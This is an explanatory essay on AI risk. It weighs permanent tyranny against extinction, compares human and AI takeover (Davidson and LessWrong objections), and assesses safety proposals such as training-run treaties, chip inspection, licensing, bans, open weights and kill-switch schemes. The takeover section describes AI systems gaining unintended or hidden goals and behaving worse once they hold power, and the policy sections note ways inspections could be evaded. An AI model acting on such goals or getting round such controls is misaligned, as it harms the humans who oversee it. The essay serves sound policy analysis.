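Television is a less comforting precedent. Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels reached some parts of Italy several years before others in the early 1980s, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei reported in 2019 that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first stood for office in 1994, and that the effect lasted for five elections. People who had watched as children also did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less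 interested in civic life. The channels showed almost no news in those early years, so viewers were not hearing political arguments.

A claim that AI is changing a whole culture needs evidence that compares communities over many years. Experiments on persuasion and skill measure effects on individuals, which may cancel out across a population. If rival chatbots pushed equal numbers of voters in opposite directions, many people might change their minds without changing the election result. If one company's chatbot pushed everybody the same way, even a shift of one percentage point would decide a close election.

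The Italian study would be hard to repeat with chatbots, because ChatGPT became available in much of the world on the same day in November 2022. The study also measured effects that took a decade or more to appear, and chatbots have been in wide use for only four years.

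## Whether lasting tyranny is a greater danger than extinction

Many AI safety researchers rank extinction as the greater danger because people who had lost their freedom, or the ability to think for themselves, would still be alive. Thiel ranks a world tyranny above extinction. Someone who calls tyranny the greater danger may mean that it is more likely than extinction or that it would be worse if it happened, and the first claim does not imply the second.

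### Multiplying the chance by the loss

The simplest way to combine likelihood and badness is to multiply them. If p is the probability of an outcome and L is how much people would lose by it, permanent tyranny is the greater danger when:

p(tyranny) × L(tyranny) > p(extinction) × L(extinction)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction has a 4% chance and permanent tyranny an 8% chance. Tyranny is then twice as likely, so it is the greater danger if it would be more than half as bad as extinction.

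Measuring the loss is harder. If a future in which people stay free is worth 100 and a future with no people is worth 0, extinction loses 100, and a 4% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 4. The loss from tyranny is 100 minus the value of the future under it.

| Future under the tyranny | Loss | Loss × 8% | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable lives, worth 80, forever | 20 | 1.6 | Extinction |
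| Poor and frightened lives, worth 30, forever | 70 | 5.6 | Tyranny |
| Lives worth nothing on balance, forever | 100 | 8 | Tyranny |
| Lives worse than not existing, at −50, forever | 150 | 12 | Tyranny |
| Lives worth 30, with an even chance that the regime falls almost at once | 35 | 2.8 | Extinction |
| Lives worth 30 for a tenth of humanity's future, then full recovery | 7 | 0.56 | Extinction |

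Two people who agree on both probabilities can therefore still disagree about which danger is greater. How long the tyranny lasts can matter more than how people live under it. Suppose humanity could otherwise survive for a million years. A tyranny of a thousand years, even one that made every life worthless, would lose 0.1 of the 100. An 8% chance of it gives an expected loss of 0.008, which is 1/500 of extinction's 4. To anyone who cares about the distant future, the tyrannies that matter most are therefore those that never end, and even a regime run by AI might struggle to last a thousand years. To someone who cares mostly about people alive today and their grandchildren, a thousand-year tyranny is about as bad as a permanent one.

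The comparison also depends on whether people who are never born lose anything. If they don't, tyranny looks much worse, because extinction harms only the people alive at the time, while a long tyranny harms one generation after another. But most people born under a tyranny would never have existed in a free world, because their parents would have met other partners or had children at other times. If their lives are worth living, it is unclear whether the tyranny has harmed them. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

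In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked ordinary people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about 23% thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The share was about 77% when the researchers added that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. Many people therefore seem to think extinction is especially bad because of the future it would destroy, and a permanent tyranny could destroy much of that future too.

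This multiplication counts freedom only as one of the things that make lives better or worse. Someone who thinks nobody has the right to rule others without their consent could object strongly to the regime in the top row, no matter what score its subjects' lives deserved.

### Why Bostrom and Ord group them together

Bostrom and Ord count permanent tyranny as the same kind of catastrophe as extinction. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His examples included a repressive totalitarian world regime. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia.

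Ord distinguishes dystopias by who wants them. A small group may force one on everybody else. Competition may trap people in one that nobody wants, as in the worst versions of gradual disempowerment. Or most people may want one, as they do in *Brave New World*.

These outcomes belong together because nobody could learn from them and try again. That is a good reason to guard against all of them in advance, but it doesn't make them equally bad. A permanent tyranny worth 45 out of 100 could well meet Bostrom's definition yet be only a little more than half as bad as extinction. The definitions also leave out a tyranny that lasts three centuries and then falls, even if it kills more people than any war in history.

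### "Better red than dead"

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about a similar choice when they debated nuclear weapons in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist weekly, between April and July 1958. In a handwritten note listed in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 77838* (2004), Russell recalled a "sharp controversy" about whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory. Russell had been willing to risk war with the Soviet Union in 1946, before either side had hydrogen bombs, but by 1958 he thought survival came first.

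Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, argued that dying for a cause is noble only if the death helps the cause. Patrick Henry, who demanded liberty or death during the American Revolution, could reasonably hope that his death would help free others. A nuclear war could not produce freedom, because it would leave corpses, bands of plunderers or, at best, harsh governments rationing what was left. Even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies claimed, Russell wrote, past tyrannies had all been reformed or swept away in time, and "while men continue to exist, improvement is possible". He also asked what right Americans and Russians had to kill millions of Indians and Africans who wanted no part in the quarrel.

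Hook (1962) doubted that people could count on a communist tyranny to end. Resistance to Hitler had drawn strength from countries that were still free or fighting him. But a communist government with the only nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People would then obey for the same reason they had disarmed, since refusing would kill innocent people for nothing. Hook also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would end all life.

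Hook called the view that people had to choose between war and surrender "patently absurd", because the balance of terror was already preventing both. He also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". Another essay in the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), dismissed both slogans, "better red than dead" and "better dead than red", as long as other options remained.

The next thirty years supported part of each case. The Soviet Union reformed and then collapsed, as Russell's reading of history suggested it might. But it had free and richer neighbors, so its fall is weak evidence that a tyranny with no rivals, the kind Hook feared, would also fall. The two superpowers also avoided nuclear war without either surrendering, though they came so close in October 1962 that this was partly luck.

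### Jaspers and the life worth living

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers refused to put survival first. In *The Future of Mankind*, published in German in 1958, he compared the atom bomb with totalitarian rule: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living." According to Time's *Books* (1961), a review of the book, the Nazis had planned to send Jaspers and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945, and the couple escaped because American troops captured Heidelberg.

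*Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet 2024) explains that Jaspers gave totalitarianism and the bomb equal weight as dangers, and ruled out submitting to totalitarian rule to escape the bomb. He thought people were most fully human when they were willing to risk their lives for something beyond survival, and that without freedom only biological existence remained. In the table, his view corresponds to a loss from tyranny at or near 100.

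Jaspers thought neither disaster would necessarily be final. A nuclear war might leave survivors, and enslaved people might one day recover their freedom. But he found little comfort in the second possibility. In his earlier work *The Question of German Guilt*, quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he imagined dictators taking over the English-speaking countries from within, so that no liberators could come from outside. He still believed that nobody could enslave humanity forever, but he compared this hope to Plato's idea that everything possible will happen somewhere in infinite time.

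The political theorist Hans Morgenthau admired Jaspers's book but, according to Bousquet, argued that nuclear war would destroy the society that gives sacrifice its meaning. People who die for a cause normally leave others behind to benefit from it and to remember them. This is a strong objection to accepting extinction for the sake of freedom, but a much weaker one to accepting a risk of extinction. Most people would think it reasonable to run a small risk of war to prevent a permanent tyranny, just as they admire someone who risks death to escape from prison.

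Jaspers's view also works better as a rule for one's own life than for everyone's. A person may choose to die rather than live under a dictator, but cannot make that choice for a neighbour's children. Jaspers's own experience counts against the harsher reading too, since he and his wife lived under Hitler for twelve years and he went on to write his book.

### How bad life under a tyranny would be

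Most people who have lived under dictators seem to have found life worth living. In a survey in June 1990, East Germans rated their satisfaction with life between six and seven out of ten on average, less than a point below West Germans. The Berlin Wall had already fallen, and people's standards adapt to what they can get, so the figure may make life under the old regime look better than it was. The scale also doesn't show how low a score must be before life is no longer worth living. Even so, a dictatorship like East Germany's probably belongs near the top of the table, while Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge belongs much lower.

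80,000 Hours lists reasons why life might be all right even if a few people held all the power, though it does not find them especially convincing. AI could create so much wealth that everyone lived better than today's richest people, if the rulers allowed it. Autocrats often censor and torture because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to do either. The people in charge might also have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

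Security could also make a ruler treat people worse. Fear of revolt gave Oman's ruler a reason to spend on welfare, and without it, people's welfare would depend on the ruler's character.

A small share of very cruel regimes could make lasting tyranny worse than extinction on average. Suppose nine permanent tyrannies in ten would be comfortable, with a loss of 20, while in the tenth a sadistic ruler would use AI to keep victims alive and suffering, with a loss of 1,100. The average loss would be 128, which is greater than the loss from extinction. Researchers call outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale "s-risks". Nobody knows how likely a sadistic ruler is, so people who take s-risks seriously may consider tyranny a greater danger than extinction even if they agree with everyone else about the typical dictator.

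### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

People might survive or be killed under either an AI takeover or a human tyranny. In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse.

Davidson argues that evolution favoured humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, and that people still often gain by being selfish. Developers, by contrast, mostly reward AI systems for seeming helpful and kind. They can also monitor what a system does, and even some of its thinking, far more closely than society can monitor a person. Davidson finds current systems nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

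However, the AI that matters here is one that has seized power, which suggests that its training went wrong. Such an AI could be more likely to have bad values than a person who seized power, even if AI systems are better than people on average. In an invented example, 90% of AI systems and 80% of people have good values. Given the chance, 1% of the good ones in each group would seize power, as would 20% of bad AI systems and 5% of bad people. About 69% of the AI systems that took over would then be bad, compared with about 56% of the people.

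Davidson thinks this effect is smaller than it looks, because having good values and accepting human control are partly separate. Developers might make a system care about people but fail to stop it from seizing power to help them. If 5% of the good systems in the example seized power, only about 31% of the systems that took over would be bad.

Davidson also expects people who seize power to be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average, and some might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals would have no such motive for hurting anyone. He thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make a catastrophic mistake, such as mishandling a threat from a rival, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid this.

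Future training may weaken Davidson's case. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks in automated environments, which reward steady progress and efficient use of resources more than kindness. Davidson concedes that a system with drives like these might use much of the future for things people would consider worthless.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One was that AI systems often learn goals their developers never intended. For example, a system meant to recognise tumours in photographs may learn to recognise the rulers that doctors place beside them. More capable systems might learn goals that people could not describe, and many such goals would lead to human extinction. Another objection was that AI systems have so far had little to gain from behaving badly. An AI with real power might act worse than it sounds,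 as people do.

One commenter thought a human ruler would almost certainly keep other people alive, because most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, even a tyrant's desire to make everyone cower. As long as people survived, things could still improve, which is close to Russell's argument. Another replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred. AI companions might also have satisfied his wish for company.

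The objection about extinction is the most serious. Davidson's evidence that AI is nice comes from systems that people can correct and switch off, so it is weak evidence about a system that has escaped their control. But his argument undermines the assumption that any human ruler would be better than any AI. That assumption could lead a government to accept a dictator as the safe option.

### What surveys have asked

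The best-known survey of AI researchers combines the two dangers in its main question, so it cannot show which one they consider more likely. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording affected the answers. It is also unclear whether respondents counted a human dictatorship, which would disempower most people but not the whole species.

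Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various situations deserved over the next thirty years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was the same for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and 86% for false information. These answers show that researchers take authoritarian use seriously. But respondents rated concern rather than probability, and the question was not limited to rulers who would stay in power forever.

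Polls of the public have similar gaps. In April 2023 YouGov asked over 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe presented 2,000 Americans with 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents rated surveillance that violated privacy and civil liberties among the most likely and most important. But surveillance is much milder than permanent tyranny, and neither poll included a question comparing tyranny with extinction. Both polls also took place before most people had much experience of AI.

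Estimates by individuals are just as hard to compare. The 23% figure for a group of fewer than 25 people gaining control of humanity's future assumes that superintelligence arrives and alignment succeeds, and it includes cases where those rulers are kind. The fact that it is higher than the researchers' 5% therefore does not show that tyranny is more likely than extinction.

### Dangers with the same causes

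Some of the same conditions make both dangers more likely, so ranking them may matter less than people think. A company racing its rivals has reason to cut short its safety tests, and also to give a few executives sole use of its best model. Secrecy can hide both an AI system's unintended goals and a loyalty that someone has planted in it, and weak oversight lets both go unnoticed. Bouvier (2024) explains in *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?* that Jaspers took a similar view of the atomic bomb and totalitarian rule, which he thought could reinforce or balance each other.

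Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction matters most when a policy lowers one risk and raises the other. If better audits cut the chance of extinction from 4% to 3% and the chance of permanent tyranny from 8% to 6%, people could support them without knowing which is worse. But suppose that merging all AI projects into one would cut the chance of extinction from 4% to 2% and raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 8% to 11%. The merger would be worthwhile only if the loss from tyranny were less than two-thirds of the loss from extinction. It would therefore make sense to someone who expected the first row of the table, make almost no difference to someone who expected the second, and look clearly harmful to someone who expected the fourth.

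Such trade-offs are plausible because concentrated power could make extinction less likely. 80,000 Hours points out that a sole AI developer would have no competitors to tempt it into neglecting safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers, and if only one group had the most dangerous AI, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* includes a simple model of that last point. It assumes that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would destroy everything if they could. At a rate of one in ten million, a group of 10,000 powerful people would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a world of eight billion equally powerful people would contain about 800. The model weighs this risk against the benefits of varied moral views, and the result is that adding powerful people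 helps up to about 10,000 and does harm beyond that. Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that one person could ever do so much damage, and the model leaves out the unfairness of excluding everyone else. Even if the model is right, power shared among 10,000 people with different values would be nothing like a dictatorship.

The benefits of concentrated power would also come only after someone had won it. 80,000 Hours warns that until then, the prospect of one group gaining permanent control would give everyone else more to lose and make powerful people more willing to take risks.

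## Whether AI can be made safe without creating a new centre of power

A government that took sole control of advanced AI could keep it from terrorists and stop companies from racing, but this exclusive access would also make it easier for its leaders to stage a coup. If everyone had the best systems, no leader could monopolise them, but many more people could use them to design a virus. A safety proposal usually reduces one of these dangers and increases the other, unless it makes the dangerous abilities themselves less harmful.

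Readers can compare the proposals by asking who gains power, who can check those people, what has to be monitored, and whether the measure can be undone if it goes wrong. The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, unlike a law, which Congress can repeal. But even temporary laws can last long past their original expiry dates. Congress set some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then kept renewing them until 2020.

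| Proposal | Who gains power | Who can check them | What somebody must monitor | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on large training runs | The governments that run it, above all the American and Chinese | Each other | Chips, large data centres and perhaps researchers | Yes, by withdrawing |
| Amodei's plan | A federal agency and the testers it licenses | Courts and Congress | A handful of companies | Yes, by repeal |
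| Superintelligence ban | A new federal department and prosecutors | Courts and Congress | Anyone who builds or owns AI with listed traits | Yes, by repeal |
| Single project | Whoever directs it | Partner governments, if it has any | Everyone outside it who might build a rival | Probably not, once it is far ahead |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with the chips to run them | Nobody in particular | Nothing | No |
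| Defensive technology | Mostly the people it protects | Its users and buyers | Germs and software flaws | Mostly |
| Subsidiarity | States, towns and associations | Local voters and members | Local uses of AI | Yes, place by place |

### What nuclear inspectors may see

A treaty on AI would need inspectors, and the closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors weigh the material, take samples, and fit seals and cameras. They look for a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium; either amount is roughly enough for one bomb. About 140 countries have also accepted a stricter protocol, which lets inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces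 of secret nuclear work.

Countries can limit inspections. A country can reject a particular inspector or remove fuel for submarine reactors from normal inspection. It can also cover equipment to protect trade secrets if it satisfies the agency in some other way. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open and never show inspectors their weapons.

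Governments kept this system from becoming a world state by giving the agency a narrow task and keeping the use of force for themselves. The agency tracks certain materials that are scarce and hard to make, so it does not need to watch ordinary people. Governments pay for it and sit on its board. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a punishment. Countries can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

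The same limits have allowed some countries to cheat. Until 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel, which has never joined the treaty, attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Keeping the agency weak guarded against it becoming too powerful, but left enforcement to countries able to use military force.

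### A treaty on large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft AI treaty in November 2025 that the United States and China would lead. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them at a registered site that inspectors could monitor.

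An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would need five years to reach the limit, so inspectors could safely ignore a group that small. A data centre with 100,000 running at the same rate would reach it in about seven hours.

Satellites can find large data centres by their power lines and cooling equipment, and the few firms that make advanced chips can report where they sell them. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run each came from. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

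In principle, inspectors could do this without reading anyone's conversations with a chatbot or taking away a company's model. But they would need to repeat parts of the training on a machine both sides trusted, and nobody has shown that this works between rival governments. The sample would also miss chips hidden outside the registered sites, much as the agency missed Iraq's secret work.

Because training keeps getting more efficient, the draft bans some AI research as well as large training runs. The research ban is the part that people who fear governments have most reason to object to. Nuclear inspectors count material, but inspectors enforcing this ban would have to find out what scientists were thinking about, which is much closer to the policing Thiel fears.

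Those who fear companies could object that the limit would protect today's leading companies, which could go on selling models they had already trained while newcomers could not legally train anything as good. People who fear extinction worry most that governments won't agree in time or that one will cheat. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never slow down. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Musk has since backed the direction of Amodei's call for a slowdown, though carrying one out would be much harder than backing it.

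No such treaty exists, and governments disagree about whether to seek one. In early September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, Forkast reports. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations later that month that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, and that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called there hours later for a single set of global standards. Burnham wants a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times's *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

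*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principle Burnham wants countries to accept, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Almost anyone could agree to this, including a dictator who expected to control the systems himself. The United States and China have taken one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline, which requires no inspectors and gives nobody any new power.

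### Amodei's plan for the leading companies

Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company can also ask inspectors to leave if it brought them in voluntarily.

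The plan Amodei published in November partly answers this by calling for laws. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked much less of developers, such as a published review by at least one independent evaluator.

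The wait between generations of models helps prevent power grabs as well as accidents. If regulators delayed only a model's public release, the company could keep using it in secret to build a better one, and the gap between insiders and everyone else would grow. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that an AI loyal to a few people, once it had taken over AI research, would be in a very strong position long before the public saw its successors. Anthropic has already delayed its own frontier model releases, which makes controls on internal use more important.

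David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leaders would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If complying cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Sacks is right that big companies can absorb fixed costs more easily, but a law can exempt smaller ones. California's 2025 AI safety law puts its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sacks also says the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier models, so this objection depends on which models Congress covers and whether it changes that later.

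Sacks and Karpf distrust the plan for different reasons, but both are suspicious of Anthropic's role in it. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. A law could reduce the grounds for suspicion by having the government choose and pay the testers, so that no company could reward a lenient one.

Officials could most easily abuse the power to block training, so Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But the American government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 without such a law, when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its best models. A law that made officials publish their reasons and defend them in court might leave them with less arbitrary power than they have now.

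In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports most of the plan but thinks it is far too weak to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the proposed wait, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
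|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These numbers come from a model with very uncertain inputs. But they show why waiting two or three months at each step would slow progress by much less than that, since researchers would keep working with the previous model. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so wants an immediate pause followed by an international deal. The group also prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. Caps would leave officials less discretion, because inspectors can count chips but would have to argue about whether a model was safe.

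Some supporters of a slowdown want something much milder. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed a public letter calling for a slowdown, as wanting a temporary one, to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate".

In early December 2026, Amodei's plan was still an outline. On 29 September, the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

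### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. They announced it on 3 September 2026, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported its introduction on the 23rd. The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements that stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

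The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

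Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would also ban any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of these traits is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, with criminal penalties for both reckless and deliberate violations.

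The ban on possession may be the most dangerous part of the bill for anyone who fears the government. Another of the listed traits is computer-hacking ability, which the sponsors attribute to today's models, and people can already download models with some of it. To enforce the ban fully, officials would have to search private computers for copies. If they enforced it only sometimes, they could choose whom to prosecute. Congress could avoid much of this by limiting the ban to organisations with large data centres.

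The sponsors want to restrain what they call AI oligarchs, but a pause might not weaken the leading companies for long. These companies would keep their chips, customers and lawyers, and might pass the new department's reviews more easily than new competitors would. Regulators also often hire from the industries they regulate, because few other people have the expertise.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Someone whose main fear is extinction has good reason to agree, because an American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory and would leave the American government with less to offer in a negotiation.

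The bill has not become law. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would only restrict the use of AI systems to build better ones, and he hopes some Republicans will support it. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, but Trump could veto either bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### One project for everyone

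A government could instead merge its country's AI companies into a single project, or several governments could run one together. Some people who fear extinction from AI like this idea, because a project with no close rivals could stop for a year to fix a problem. One set of models is also easier to protect from theft than five.

Merging the leading AI companies would not necessarily slow AI development. On Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025, combining OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have created a project with 2.6 times the computing power of the largest of them. Foreign governments might respond by speeding up their own work. The project would also lose the outside experts who now find faults in rival companies' models, since most of them would either work for it or lack access to comparable models.

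Putting officials in charge might satisfy people who fear companies, but the officials would depend on the companies' engineers and might govern in partnership with their executives. For people who fear governments, this is the worst proposal in the table, because it creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. By the time anyone wanted to break up the project, its leaders might have the means to refuse.

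A multinational project would be safer if no member could use the AI alone. The partners could, for instance, store parts of the model in different countries and require several governments to approve each major use. Some nuclear missiles have a similar safeguard, in which two officers have to turn their keys together to launch. Shared control would protect the partners from one another, but it would not protect outsiders if the partners acted together. As of December 2026, no government has merged its leading AI companies into a single project, and the companies still compete for chips, staff and customers.

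### Releasing the models

Open-weight models spread power without an inspector, a treaty or a new department. A town council or dissident newspaper can run one on its own machines, and neither the developer nor a government can switch it off or quietly change the political slant of its answers. No other proposal protects as directly against the falsified history that Sacks fears.

The developer also loses the ability to stop misuse. Users can retrain a downloaded model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, often at little cost. One remedy is to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material in the first place. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of a fairly small model. The model resisted learning the material even when trained on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and it was about as good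 as before at unrelated tasks. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and a very capable model might work out much of the missing material.

People who fear extinction object most strongly to model releases that nobody can reverse. A company can turn off a model on its own servers if it discovers that the model has a hidden goal, but it can't turn off 10,000 copies that other people hold. VandeHei and Allen note that this is partly why safety advocates worry about smaller models, and it is also a problem for any law that covers only giant companies.

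Open weights limit corporate power less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A company with far more chips keeps its advantage, and it can stop publishing its models at any time. Open weights also help autocrats, who no longer need a foreign supplier's permission once they have downloaded a model and bought enough chips.

One compromise is to release models openly only after a delay. Open-weight models already lag closed ones by some months, which gives developers time to test what their closed models can do and to warn hospitals or software companies what criminals will soon be able to do with an open-weight model. The delay helps only if those organisations use it to repair their defences.

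### Making defence easier than attack

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme based on that last point in a 2023 essay. He called it "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to develop technologies faster if they protect everyone without giving anyone control over others. His examples include air filters, rapid vaccines, software that mathematicians can prove free of certain flaws, and ways for the public to check misleading claims.

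Suppose each person who catches an engineered virus infects three others. If cleaner air prevents 70% of those infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. At 60%, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak keeps growing. A strong enough defence would work without identifying the attacker, so it would weaken Bostrom's argument that dangerous inventions require police who can watch almost everyone. It might also make open-weight models much safer to release.

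Defence is sometimes hard to separate from attack. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them. According to Scientific American, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding such flaws. If the company lets only selected organisations use such a model, it gains the power to decide who can use it to defend themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Buterin's aim of decentralisation.

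Filters and secure software would also do little against a superintelligence that wanted to take over and could invent other methods. Buterin recognises this, and in January 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if stricter legal liability proved insufficient. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, gave permission each week, and that permission would have to cover all of the chips or none.

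This is an ingenious answer to the problem of who controls the controllers, because the three bodies could stop everyone's large chips, including those of their own supporters, but could not disable only an enemy's. They would not need to read anyone's data. Any one of the three could still resort to blackmail by threatening to withhold permission, which would shut down hospitals and businesses that had come to rely on AI. A government might also secretly build chips without the switch, so somebody would still have to inspect chip factories.

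Older chips would be a temporary problem. If the world's computing power tripled every year, chips sold before the rule took effect would make up a third of the total after one year and under 4% after three. This decline would be fast for an industrial policy but slow if an intelligence explosion had already started. No government requires such a switch, and defensive technologies have mostly developed without a common plan.

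### Keeping decisions close to the people they affect

Subsidiarity, the principle that Leo XIV applies to AI, would divide these powers among several bodies instead of giving them all to one. Each decision would go to the smallest body able to handle it. A parish council can decide whether its school uses an AI tutor, but it cannot stop a virus designed on another continent. International inspectors might therefore check the largest training runs, while national agencies test models and towns decide whether their police may use facial recognition.

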